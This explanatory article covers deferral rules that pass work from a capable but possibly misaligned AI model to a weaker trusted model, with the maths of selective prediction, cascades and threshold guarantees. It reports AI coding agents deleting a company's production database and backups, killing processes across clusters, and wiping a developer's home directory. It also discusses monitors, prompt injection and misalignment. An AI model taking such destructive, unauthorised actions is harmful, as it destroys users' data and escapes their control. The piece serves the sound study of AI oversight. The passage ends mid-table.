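# When a capable AI model should hand control to a weaker but better aligned one

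## The capable model, the trusted model and the rule between them

A deferral rule is a procedure for choosing, case by case, which of two AI models acts. It is most useful when one model is more capable but nobody is sure how far to trust it, and the other is weaker but better understood. The rule is an attempt to do better than using only the strong model, which means accepting whatever risk it carries, or only the weak one, which means giving up much of what the strong model is good for.

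In April 2026 an AI coding agent, which can run commands as well as write code, deleted the live database that customers of PocketOS depended on. PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working through the coding tool Cursor. It had misinterpreted a routine task, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). By the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the company's cloud provider deleted both the database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

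Suppose a second model had been available just before that call went out. It is weaker than Opus 4.6, but its developers have tested it at length on similar work and have rarely seen it do damage. It might write a narrower command, stop and ask the founder, or do the job slowly and badly. The *capable model* is the stronger of the two, whose alignment is in doubt, and the *trusted model* is the weaker one, which people believe to be better aligned. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour fits what the people it serves want. To *hand over*, or *defer*, is to let the trusted model act in place of the capable one. The *deferral rule* is the function that decides whether to do so in each case, which can be a whole request, a proposed answer or a single step in a longer job.

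AI companies have had similar near misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident log that includes an agent attempting migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check flagged those commands before they ran. A model that does this kind of checking, scoring requests or actions for danger, is called a *monitor*. Anthropic's monitor blocks an action and leaves the same agent to find another route. Handing over control goes further, because a different model takes over the work.

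### Three reasons for handing over

The most familiar reason to hand over control is that the capable model may be wrong about a diagnosis, a translation or, as at PocketOS, what a command will destroy. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) starts from the observation that AI systems often fail on hard inputs and on inputs unlike their training data, which is a serious limitation in healthcare, finance and autonomous driving.

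A handoff can also guard against misuse, where the capable model's answer may be correct but a user could do harm with it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that detect requests to Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is the reason for sending them to it.

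The capable model may also be misaligned and act competently against the people it serves. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, among four causes of dangerous actions, but says it does not currently see this in practice. In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had left it more uncertain.

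The other three causes on Anthropic's list are honest mistakes, overeager behaviour and prompt injection. Honest mistakes belong under error. An overeager agent is trying to help but oversteps what the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. In prompt injection, instructions planted in a file or web page hijack the agent. Overeager behaviour and prompt injection are harder to classify. Neither requires a model with bad aims of its own, but both lead to actions the user never approved, so for a deferral rule they are probably closer to misalignment than to error. The list omits misuse because auto mode is meant to protect users from their agents, not to stop users from harming others.

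Most deferral research studies predictive error, meaning how often or how badly a model's output misses the true answer. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys methods for abstaining, choosing between models and deferring to people, and these methods focus on that kind of error. This literature supplies most of the mathematics that a deferral rule needs, but not all of its signals carry over to misuse and misalignment. The capable model's confidence helps predict error because an unsure model tends to be wrong more often. It is nearly useless for detecting misuse, since the worst outcome is a confident and accurate recipe for a cyberattack. It also does little to detect misalignment, because a model can carry out a harmful plan without being unsure how to do it.

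### Where the rule can sit

Rules can also differ in when they apply. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) describe three kinds of system in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. Some choose a model before it generates anything, some choose after seeing a response, and multi-stage systems move from one model to another in sequence.

A rule that acts *before the model answers* can use only the request and what its designers know about the two models. The advantage is that the capable model never runs on the cases handed over, so it uses no compute and can do no harm there. The weakness is that a harmless request can lead to a harmful action. The PocketOS task was routine, so a rule based only on the request would probably not have handed it over.

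A rule applied *after the model has proposed an output* has much more information, because it can examine the answer or the exact command. It also costs more, because the capable model runs every time and the trusted model runs as well whenever the rule hands over. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) makes the equivalent point about systems that try a small model first. Waiting for the small model's answer means paying for that model on every query, while a router that chooses beforehand avoids that expense on the queries it sends elsewhere. With agents, the rule also has to come between the proposal and its execution, since a review even ten seconds later would have been too late to help PocketOS.

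The rule can also run at each step *during a long task*, so that evidence builds up. In auto mode, for example, an agent only has to retry after one blocked action, but after three in a row, or twenty in one session, it can no longer continue without a human. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing among models. At every step, its router can stop with the current answer or use the responses so far to choose any model it has not yet called. The drawback of switching late is that the trusted model has to take over work it did not begin.

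### Selective prediction, learning to defer and cascades

Three bodies of research deal with rules of this kind, and their terms overlap enough to cause confusion.

*Selective prediction* gives a single model the choice between answering and abstaining. Ruggieri and Pugnana write it as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is the model and $g$ is a selection function: if $g(x) = 1$ the model answers case $x$, and if $g(x) = 0$ it stays silent. In practice $g$ usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two quantities describe how such a rule performs. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model keeps,

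$$\phi(g) = E[g(X)],$$

and *selective risk* is its average loss on those cases alone,

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(g)},$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $f(X)$ when the truth is $Y$. If every mistake costs 1 and every correct answer 0, selective risk is simply an error rate.

Suppose a capable model receives 1,000 cases, handles 900 of them and gets 18 of those wrong. Its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 18/900, or 2%. If the remaining 100 go to a trusted model, the *deferral rate* is 10%. If the capable model would have handled 60 of those 100 without harm, those 60 are *false flags*.

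Selective risk ignores the 100 cases that the capable model gave up. That is reasonable if nobody answers them, but if another model does, its mistakes count as well. *Learning to defer* trains a rule to choose who answers, and penalises the system for the receiver's errors. The receiver was originally a human expert, and Ruggieri and Pugnana use the term only in that case, calling a choice between two models "dynamic model selection". Others use it more broadly. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the receiver may be a person or a pre-trained model, and the penalty for deferring is the receiver's own loss on the case plus a base penalty for consulting it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the aim as assigning each input to the most suitable of several experts, with penalties that vary by input. Unlike a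 confidence threshold, learning to defer considers how well the receiver would do. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, summarises the original argument for this: where the model is very unsure, the person taking over may be just as inaccurate, so it can be better to use that person's time on other cases where they would beat the model.

A *cascade* is a sequence of models in which a cheap model tries first and a more expensive one takes over if the cheap model's answer looks unreliable. The test of reliability can be very simple. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes a cascade for code generation that moves to a later stage only when the code from an earlier one fails a test.

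A user setting determines whether Claude Fable 5 defers or abstains when a request is flagged. By default, it defers by passing the request to a less capable model. If the user turns switching off, it abstains. According to an Anthropic help page, the conversation then pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model by hand.

### The usual direction, reversed

Almost all cascades run from weaker models to stronger ones. Moslem and Kelleher define cascading as starting with smaller, faster models and moving to larger, more capable ones when the first response is not good enough. *Gatekeeper* (2025) explicitly assumes that its small model is strictly less capable than the large one that receives its difficult cases. Learning to defer does not assume that the receiver is always more capable, but the receiver is still typically an expert, consulted because they may know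 better.

When a capable model hands control to a trusted one, the receiver is, on average, worse at the task. This is the reverse of the usual set-up, so several of that set-up's conveniences disappear.

One difference from a cascade is that too much caution can make the results worse. A cascade that escalates too often wastes money, but its answers should get no worse. When a rule hands over to a weaker model too often, every false flag risks a poorer answer or an unfinished job. Missed handovers also have different consequences. A cascade that fails to escalate leaves the user with a weak model's wrong answer, while a rule that fails to hand over may leave a capable agent free to delete a database.

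Another difference is the source of the signal. *Gatekeeper* bases its decisions on the small model's own outputs and trains that model to separate its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. Reversing the design would base the decision on signals from the capable model, whose behaviour is in question. That may be tolerable for ordinary errors, but it is hard to see why anyone should rely on it for misalignment.

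A larger model is not always better, even for accuracy. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) criticises cascades for assuming that each successive model is better and switching whenever the smaller one is unsure. It instead trains its rule to predict a "gain", a case that the small model gets wrong and the large model gets right. This idea applies fairly well when a capable model hands control to a trusted one, where a gain would be a case in which the capable model would do harm and the trusted model would not. The rule for handing over also needs to count losses, where the capable model would have done the job safely and the trusted model fails at it.

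### What "better aligned" can mean

All of this depends on the trusted model deserving its name. "Better aligned" can sound like a claim about a model's character, which would be difficult to check. A narrower definition is more useful for a deferral rule. The trusted model is better aligned on a given set of cases if it is less likely to take a harmful action on them:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{trusted model acts}) < P(\text{harm} \mid \text{capable model acts}).$$

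Both probabilities refer to the cases that the rule will hand over. An excellent record in answering medical questions does not show that a model is safe with a company's servers. The definition does not specify what counts as harm or how much worse some harms are than others, so whoever sets up the rule has to decide both first.

Testing can then estimate the two rates. Testers could give the capable model and the trusted one the same tasks and score their sessions on the two scales behind Anthropic's August 2026 data on Claude Code. A grading model scored sessions for severity, from 0 for a fully reversible change on the user's own machine to 10 for irreversible, company-wide damage, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic used the scales to compare ways of supervising an agent, not to compare models. At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of sessions with manual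 approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic drew these sessions from ones its safety systems had already flagged, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

Serious harm is rare, which makes its rate hard to measure. If a model completes $n$ independent test cases with no harmful action, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of harmful actions is below about $3/n$. A thousand clean cases are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. Real examples are also scarce. Anthropic collected only 52 real overeager actions for its original auto mode test set, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to catch and label it.

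A weaker model is not necessarily a safer one, so it needs testing before it is trusted. The Fable 5 fallback, which passes some requests to Opus 4.8, shows why. Anthropic's automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and a similar level in Opus 4.8. On that evidence, Opus 4.8 is a sensible fallback for requests that Fable 5 is too skilled to be allowed to answer, but it would be a poor choice of trusted model for somebody worried about misalignment, unless other tests showed that it was better aligned.

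A weaker model can also do harm by accident. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable to stop his coding agents from filling a disk with temporary files. According to *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), Fable began an adversarial review of its own design, which he had not requested, and the review triggered the safety classifier twice. The work passed to Claude Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 spotted a real hazard, a link in the temporary folder that could lead a delete command to files elsewhere, and wrote a script meant to delete only temporary files. It then tested the script by trying to delete his home directory, and the protection failed. Guillemot lost 700 GB and a week's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, though he later reconstructed files through disk recovery.

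Tom's Hardware suggested that the downgrade may have contributed. One episode isn't enough to tell, and Fable might have made the same mistake. But the classifier was screening for misuse, which didn't require anyone to check how Opus 4.8 behaves when it takes over a half-built script full of delete commands.

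## The best rule compares the two models case by case

Suppose a capable model has a 60% chance of getting a case right. Whether to hand the case over depends on the trusted model's chance. A handover will probably help if that chance is 75% and probably hurt if it is 40%, even though the capable model's chance is the same in both situations.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues made this comparison exact in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). They were writing about ordinary cascades, but their result holds however good either model is, including when the receiver is the weaker of the two.

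### Deriving the rule

Take two models whose training is finished, and a case $x$. Let $p_{\text{capable}}(x)$ be the probability that the capable model gets the case right, and $p_{\text{trusted}}(x)$ the same probability for the trusted model. The deferral rule $r$ sets $r(x)=1$ to hand the case over and $r(x)=0$ to leave it with the capable model. Suppose that every wrong answer costs 1 and every handover costs $c$, which covers things like computing time and delay. The expected cost per case, or *risk*, is then

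$$R(r) = P(\text{capable wrong},\, r(X)=0) + P(\text{trusted wrong},\, r(X)=1) + c\,P(r(X)=1).$$

Start with a system that never hands over, so that its risk is simply the capable model's error rate. Now hand over one case. The system sheds the capable model's chance of error on that case, $1-p_{\text{capable}}(x)$. In exchange it takes on the trusted model's chance of error, $1-p_{\text{trusted}}(x)$, and pays $c$. The net change in expected cost is

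$$p_{\text{capable}}(x) - p_{\text{trusted}}(x) + c.$$

If this number is negative, the handover lowers the risk. Handing over one case has no effect on the others, so a designer can settle each one separately. The best possible rule therefore hands over exactly when

$$p_{\text{trusted}}(x) - p_{\text{capable}}(x) > c.$$

With $c = 0.05$, the rule hands over a case on which the capable model's chance is 60% and the weaker model's is 75%, which saves 0.10 on average. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) had already proved the rule for the case where deferring carries no penalty and the receiver is an expert, typically a human.

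The probabilities depend on what $x$ contains. It contains only the request if the rule acts before the capable model answers, but can also include the proposed command if the rule acts afterwards.

### What a wrong decision costs

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so every real rule will sometimes disagree with the best one, $r^*$. The resulting loss is the rule's *excess risk*, or regret. Jitkrittum and colleagues' formula for it amounts to

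$$R(r) - R(r^*) = E\big[\,|p_{\text{trusted}}(X) - p_{\text{capable}}(X) - c|\,\cdot \mathbf{1}\{r(X) \neq r^*(X)\}\big].$$

Only cases where the two rules disagree add to this average, and each adds the distance between its true gap and the break-even point. Suppose $c$ is zero and a rule wrongly hands over 100 cases. The expected damage is one extra error if the trusted model is one percentage point worse on each case, and 50 extra errors if it is 50 points worse. The share of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of a rule's quality, because it counts small and large mistakes equally.

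The same paper also proves a limit on the damage from bad estimates. If a designer estimates the gap between the models with a typical (root-mean-square) error of $\delta$ and applies the rule to those estimates, the excess risk is at most $2\delta$. An error of three percentage points in the gap would therefore add at most six errors per 100 cases, and usually far fewer, since most cases are not close to the threshold where the rule switches models.

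### Adding harm to the comparison

If only accuracy mattered, a trusted model that was worse at everything would never receive a case. Such a model is useful because some of the capable model's actions could be much worse than a wrong answer. A rule that assigns every mistake a loss of 1 doesn't account for this difference.

In *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this result for any number of models and any way of scoring their outputs. The best router sends each case to the model with the lowest expected loss, after adding a penalty for the cost of running it. They wanted to save computation, but a designer could also include harm in the loss.

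Let $e$ be the probability that a model fails at a task and $q$ the probability that it commits a harmful act while attempting it. A failure costs 1 and a harmful act costs $H$, so $H = 50$ means that one harmful act is as bad as 50 failed tasks. Leaving the case with the capable model has an expected cost of $e_{\text{capable}} + Hq_{\text{capable}}$. Handing it over costs $e_{\text{trusted}} + Hq_{\text{trusted}} + c$. The rule should hand over when

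$$H\,(q_{\text{capable}} - q_{\text{trusted}}) > (e_{\text{trusted}} - e_{\text{capable}}) + c.$$

The left side is the harm that a handover is expected to prevent. The right side is the expected loss from work that fails because of the handover, plus the loss from switching itself. All four probabilities can vary from case to case.

An agent can both fail a task and cause harm. If it botches the task and deletes a database along the way, the total loss is $1 + H$. Using a single value of $H$ is a simplification, because it treats deleting a scratch file as being as harmful as deleting a company's backups. Where severity varies, a designer can replace $Hq$ with the expected damage, using a severity scale like the one Anthropic applied to its coding sessions.

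### A worked example

Suppose an agent does two types of task. Routine tasks affect nothing important, while sensitive ones involve things like live databases or passwords. Let $H = 50$ and $c = 0$. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Task type | Model | Failure rate | Harm rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Capable | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.15 |
| Routine | Trusted | 30% | 0.01% | 0.30 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.305 |
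| Sensitive | Capable | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.60 |
| Sensitive | Trusted | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.35 |

The trusted model is one-tenth as likely to do harm on both types of task, yet the rule hands over only the sensitive ones, because the decision depends on the difference between the harm rates rather than their ratio. The trusted model fails 20 percentage points more often, so a handover is worthwhile only if it cuts the harm rate by more than 0.20/50, or 0.4 percentage points. It cuts the rate by 0.09 points on routine tasks and by 0.9 points on sensitive ones.

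If 10% of tasks are sensitive, always using the capable model gives an average loss of 0.195 per task, and always using the trusted model gives 0.310. The rule gives 0.170, about 13% less than always using the capable model. This assumes that the rule correctly classifies every task as sensitive or not, and detection errors reduce the gain.

People may disagree about whether a harmful act is as bad as 50 failures, but in this example a wide range of values leads to the same decision. Handing over sensitive tasks is better once $H$ exceeds about 22, and handing over routine ones as well is better only once $H$ exceeds about 222. Between those values, the best rule is to hand over only the sensitive tasks.

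Testers also only need to know whether the difference between the models' harm rates exceeds the break-even gap of 0.4 points, which is easier than measuring either rate precisely. If the trusted model completes 1,000 sensitive test tasks without harm, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. If the capable model's rate on the same tasks is at least 0.7%, the difference is then probably more than 0.4 points, even though the trusted model's exact rate is unknown.

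### A cap on handovers, or a price for each one

A company may find it hard to say what a handover costs, but easy to say that at most 5% of its customers' requests should go to a weaker model. It then wants the lowest expected cost from failures and harm subject to

$$P(r(X)=1) \leq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest deferral rate it will accept. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, a cap and a price lead to the same rule: for every $\tau$ there is some $c \geq 0$ that produces it.

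To see why, we can sort all the cases by how much a handover would save, then hand them over from the top of the list until we reach the cap or the savings run out. The saving on the last case handed over acts as the threshold, since the cases above it save more and those below it save less.

The rule also has to handle ties, which are common in the worked example. Sensitive tasks make up 10% of the total, and each handover saves 0.25. Under a 5% cap, the threshold for handing over a task is also exactly 0.25, so every sensitive task is a tie. Tossing a coin for each one hands over half of them on average and gives an average loss of 0.1825. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proves that the best router for a given budget generally needs this kind of randomness. Randomness also makes the best rule easier to compute. *A Unifying Post-Processing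 Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) shows that finding the best rule without it can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

Charusaie and Samadi's framework also covers other kinds of limit, including caps on particular types of error. A company that finds it hard to decide how much weight to give harm could use the same approach. Instead of choosing $H$, it could set the highest rate of harmful acts it will tolerate and look for the rule with the fewest failures within that limit. The limit then implies a value of $H$. In the worked example, the capable model alone does harm on 0.19% of tasks. A limit of 0.1% leads to the rule already described, which hands over every sensitive task and no routine ones.

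### When the capable model's confidence is enough

A simple confidence threshold ignores the receiving model, yet it often works well. Jitkrittum and colleagues give a condition that explains why. If ranking the cases by $p_{\text{capable}}(x)$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p_{\text{capable}}(x) - p_{\text{trusted}}(x)$, a threshold on the capable model's chance of being right picks out the same cases as the best rule at every deferral rate.

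The lists match when the receiver is equally reliable on every case, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the order unchanged. They also match when both models tend to fail on the same cases but the receiver fails less often. Ordinary cascades often come close to this, since the larger model does well on nearly all the cases where the smaller one does badly. In one test, Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a tiny network with a highly accurate one to recognise handwritten digits, and the threshold performed about as well as more elaborate rules. Dekoninck and colleagues similarly conclude that, in cascades of language models, a threshold is the best strategy only if estimates of the later models' quality and cost contain no case-specific information.

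The condition depends on the capable model's true chance of being right. In practice, a threshold has to use the model's reported confidence, which may not match that chance. Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee is a separate problem. But even if reported confidence matched the true chance exactly, a threshold would fail in the worked example, because the capable model fails on 10% of both routine and sensitive tasks, so its chance of success doesn't distinguish them. If the threshold hands over a random 10% of tasks, the average loss is 0.206, which is worse than never handing over.

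### Three settings in which confidence misleads

Jitkrittum and colleagues also tested image classifiers in settings chosen so that the two lists would not match. They compared confidence thresholds with small networks trained to estimate how the receiver would compare with the sender on the same image. The networks used the sender's outputs, so the receiver did not have to run before the decision. One version learned from examples marked +1 where only the receiver was right, −1 where only the sender was right, and 0 otherwise.

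Confidence thresholds failed most clearly when the receiver was a specialist. The sender was a small network trained on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The receiver was a larger network trained on every image in the 119 dog categories and a varying share of the other images. When it was trained on all the other images too, it was a good generalist, and confidence thresholds did about as well as any other rule. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, thresholds did worse than the learned rules. They sent the receiver any image on which the sender had low confidence, including images of other things that the receiver was even less likely to classify correctly. The learned rules sent it mostly dogs, and their advantage was largest when the deferral rate was low. With a specialist receiver, all the accuracies were between roughly 58% and 65%, so the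 differences were a few percentage points at most.

Noisy labels caused a different kind of waste. The researchers used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the categories. Neither model could do better than chance on the affected cases, but a threshold still handed them over because the sender was unsure about them. The learned rules could leave those cases with the sender and hand over others instead, which made them more accurate across a wide range of deferral rates. The same thing happened on a set of web images in which 60% of the labels were noisy, so the effect doesn't depend on artificial noise.

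For the third setting, the researchers created a distribution shift. They trained both models on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some categories had 500 images each and the rest had 50, then tested them on a set in which every category was equally common. The larger receiver did better on the rare categories. A threshold on the sender's confidence could not account for this, but the rule trained on the +1, 0 and −1 examples learned to pass images from those categories to the receiver. The rule's advantage became clearer as the imbalance grew.

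A learned rule can overfit, even if it is a very small network. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other images, the difference between the two models was harder to predict, and such a rule did well on its training data but poorly on new images.

### A weaker trusted model resembles a specialist

A trusted model is usually a generalist, unlike a dog classifier, but how far it falls behind the capable model can also vary from case to case. It may be nearly as good on easy tasks and far worse on hard ones. Suppose the capable model is right 99% of the time on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, while the trusted model is right 97% and 20% of the time. A confidence threshold hands over the hard cases first when it should start with the easy ones, because each handover loses 50 percentage points of accuracy on a hard case and only two on an easy one.

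Recent experiments with weaker receivers are consistent with this. *System Switch* (2026) studied a fast model that picks commands in a game and passes its least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. For the version with specific training, handing over to a weaker reasoner never raised accuracy above what the fast model achieved alone. Handing over the least confident decisions still beat handing over random ones, so the confidence signal did help identify the fast model's mistakes, but the weaker reasoner didn't do well enough on those decisions to improve overall accuracy.

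*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) found something similar with a small specialised model and the general-purpose Gemma 4 31B, which was less accurate on the task. Passing the least confident 10% of answers to Gemma from a version of the small model trained on the full data lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%. On a different task, PubMedQA, accuracy rose slightly with the same procedure, from 79.6% to 80.0%.

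A weaker receiver can still help where its strengths differ from the sender's. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with the strongest available detector of false statements and passes on its least confident judgements. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the cascade passed on 20–30% of items. For another type, passing on any share of items made the results worse. A single threshold for all the types would have mixed helpful handovers with harmful ones.

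Two models may also be too alike for a handover to help. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A company that uses its own older model as the trusted one should therefore expect it to repeat some of the capable model's errors. The study looked at wrong answers, not harmful actions, but it would be unwise to assume that harmful tendencies are less correlated.

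A trusted model is most like the dog classifier when it comes to harm. It might never be more accurate than the capable model and still be the better choice on tasks where the capable model is dangerous, such as the sensitive tasks in the worked example. Its speciality would be causing less damage on those tasks. Like the dog classifier, it could also be overconfident outside its speciality. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a version trained only on dogs was often highly confident about pictures of other things. A rule that only compares the two models' confidence may therefore send a case to the trusted model because of this misplaced confidence.

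### How well anyone can estimate the comparison

The best rule needs probabilities for each case, and research on routers, which choose among language models, suggests these are hard to learn from the request alone. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best methods had almost the same accuracy, 10 to 30 percentage points below an oracle that picks a correct answer whenever any model has one. Luck in individual answers explained little of this gap. On one benchmark, about 93% of it remained when the researchers used the majority result of ten attempts instead of a single attempt.

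Lu and colleagues found that the routers had mostly learned which models were strong overall, not which would succeed on a particular hard question. Ten times as much training data, along with a larger text encoder and more thorough training, added only 1.24 points on average. A router like this would be nearly useless for choosing between a capable model and a weaker trusted one, because it would leave almost every case with the capable model.

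Learning which model is best for a type of task is easier than learning which is best for each question. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 29 of the questions, the best single model failed and another model succeeded. Assigning one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of them. Lee chose the assignments and scored them on the same questions, so the real benefit is probably smaller. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a much larger comparison covering 33 models and 21 datasets, found a similar pattern. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model averaged 68.0 and the best router 71.9. The router's score was close to the 73.1 achieved by choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight, but far below the 91.6 for a perfect choice on each question.

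These results are fairly encouraging for a rule concerned with harm, although all of the benchmarks measure accuracy. The worked example gets its whole benefit from a table with two rows. A designer can often fill in such a table by asking what the task gives an agent access to and whether anyone could undo the result, without predicting how either model will behave on a particular request. The rows should describe what the agent is about to do as well as what the user asked for. Otherwise the PocketOS job would have gone into the routine row and stayed with the capable model.

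## Handing over when the capable model is unsure

A table of task types treats all tasks of the same type alike. To distinguish between them, a rule needs a signal that varies from case to case. The signal with the longest history is the capable model's own uncertainty. The model keeps the cases it is confident about and hands over the rest.

### Chow's rule

The theory began with pattern recognition systems that could decline to classify an unclear input. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best rule for when to decline. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $a$. If the model's best answer to case $x$ has probability $p(x)$ of being right, answering costs $1-p(x)$ on average. The model should therefore decline when

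$$1 - p(x) > a.$$

With $a = 0.2$, the model declines whenever its best answer is less than 80% likely to be right. This rule makes the same comparison as the previous section but replaces the trusted model with a fixed penalty for declining, so the decision doesn't depend on who handles the case next.

A limit on errors or handovers can replace the penalty for each handover. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's version, which uses a penalty, with two that use limits. One keeps as many cases as possible without exceeding a set error rate, and the other keeps a set share of cases and makes the error rate as low as possible. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the expected loss.

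All of this assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. The equivalent for an agent would be a separate threshold for each type of task.

### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the threshold lets the model keep more cases, but usually raises its error rate on them. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) called this the risk-coverage trade-off. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk at each level of coverage.

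The table below gives six points on such a curve, taken from Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They set thresholds for an image classifier on ImageNet and measured the results on held-out images.

| Target error rate | Images kept | Images declined | Error rate on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 4.7% |
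| 10% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 9.9% |
| 15% | 76.8% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 13.2% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 3.9% | 24.5% |

The curve also indicates how accurate a second model would have to be. Relaxing the target from 10% to 15% adds about 12% of the images, and the classifier gets roughly 42% of these wrong. A second model would have to get more than about 58% of them right to do better. The error rates in the last column don't show this, because they average the doubtful images with many easy ones.

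El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the end of the curve where the model must never be wrong. They assumed that the data contain no noise and that one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. The learner finds every candidate that fits the training data and answers only when all of them agree. Its answers are always right because the perfect classifier is one of those candidates. They proved that no other strategy with zero error can answer more cases. With a finite number of candidates, the share of cases the learner declines shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. With infinitely many, it may have to decline everything, even if the candidates are as simple as straight lines dividing two groups of points.

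### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A confidence threshold may look safe on the questions used to choose it only by luck. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for thresholds above which a small language model would be at least 75% accurate on medical exam questions. For one version of the model, the chosen threshold gave 81.0% accuracy on the validation questions but only 72.2% on new ones. Only about 21 of the 1,272 validation questions (1.7%) met that threshold, so about two lucky answers could account for the gap.

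Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for luck. The designer chooses a target error rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the guarantee will fail. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Take $m$ labelled cases that played no part in training the model, and sort them by the model's confidence.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the $n$ cases at or above it and the $k$ errors among them.
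3. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}.$$

4. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat on the remaining half of the list, for $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps in total.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. The bound is therefore the error rate at which a result this good would be very unlikely. $\delta$ must be divided by the number of steps because each step is another chance to get a low error count by luck.

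With 5,000 cases and $\delta = 0.001$, the search takes 13 steps. If the model kept 1,000 cases and got none of them wrong, the bound on its error rate would still be about 0.94%. This caution need not reduce coverage much when data are plentiful and the confidence score is good. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 1%. Their classifier kept 78.6% of the new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

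The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the model then keeps fewer cases or misses the target.

### Testing each threshold as a hypothesis

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalised this idea. The method starts with a list of candidate thresholds and assumes that each one has an error rate above the limit $\alpha$ until the data reject that hypothesis. The evidence against the hypothesis is a p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$. A small p-value means that the threshold is probably safe.

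Here is an invented example with 1,000 held-out cases, a limit of $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$.

| Confidence threshold | Cases kept | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
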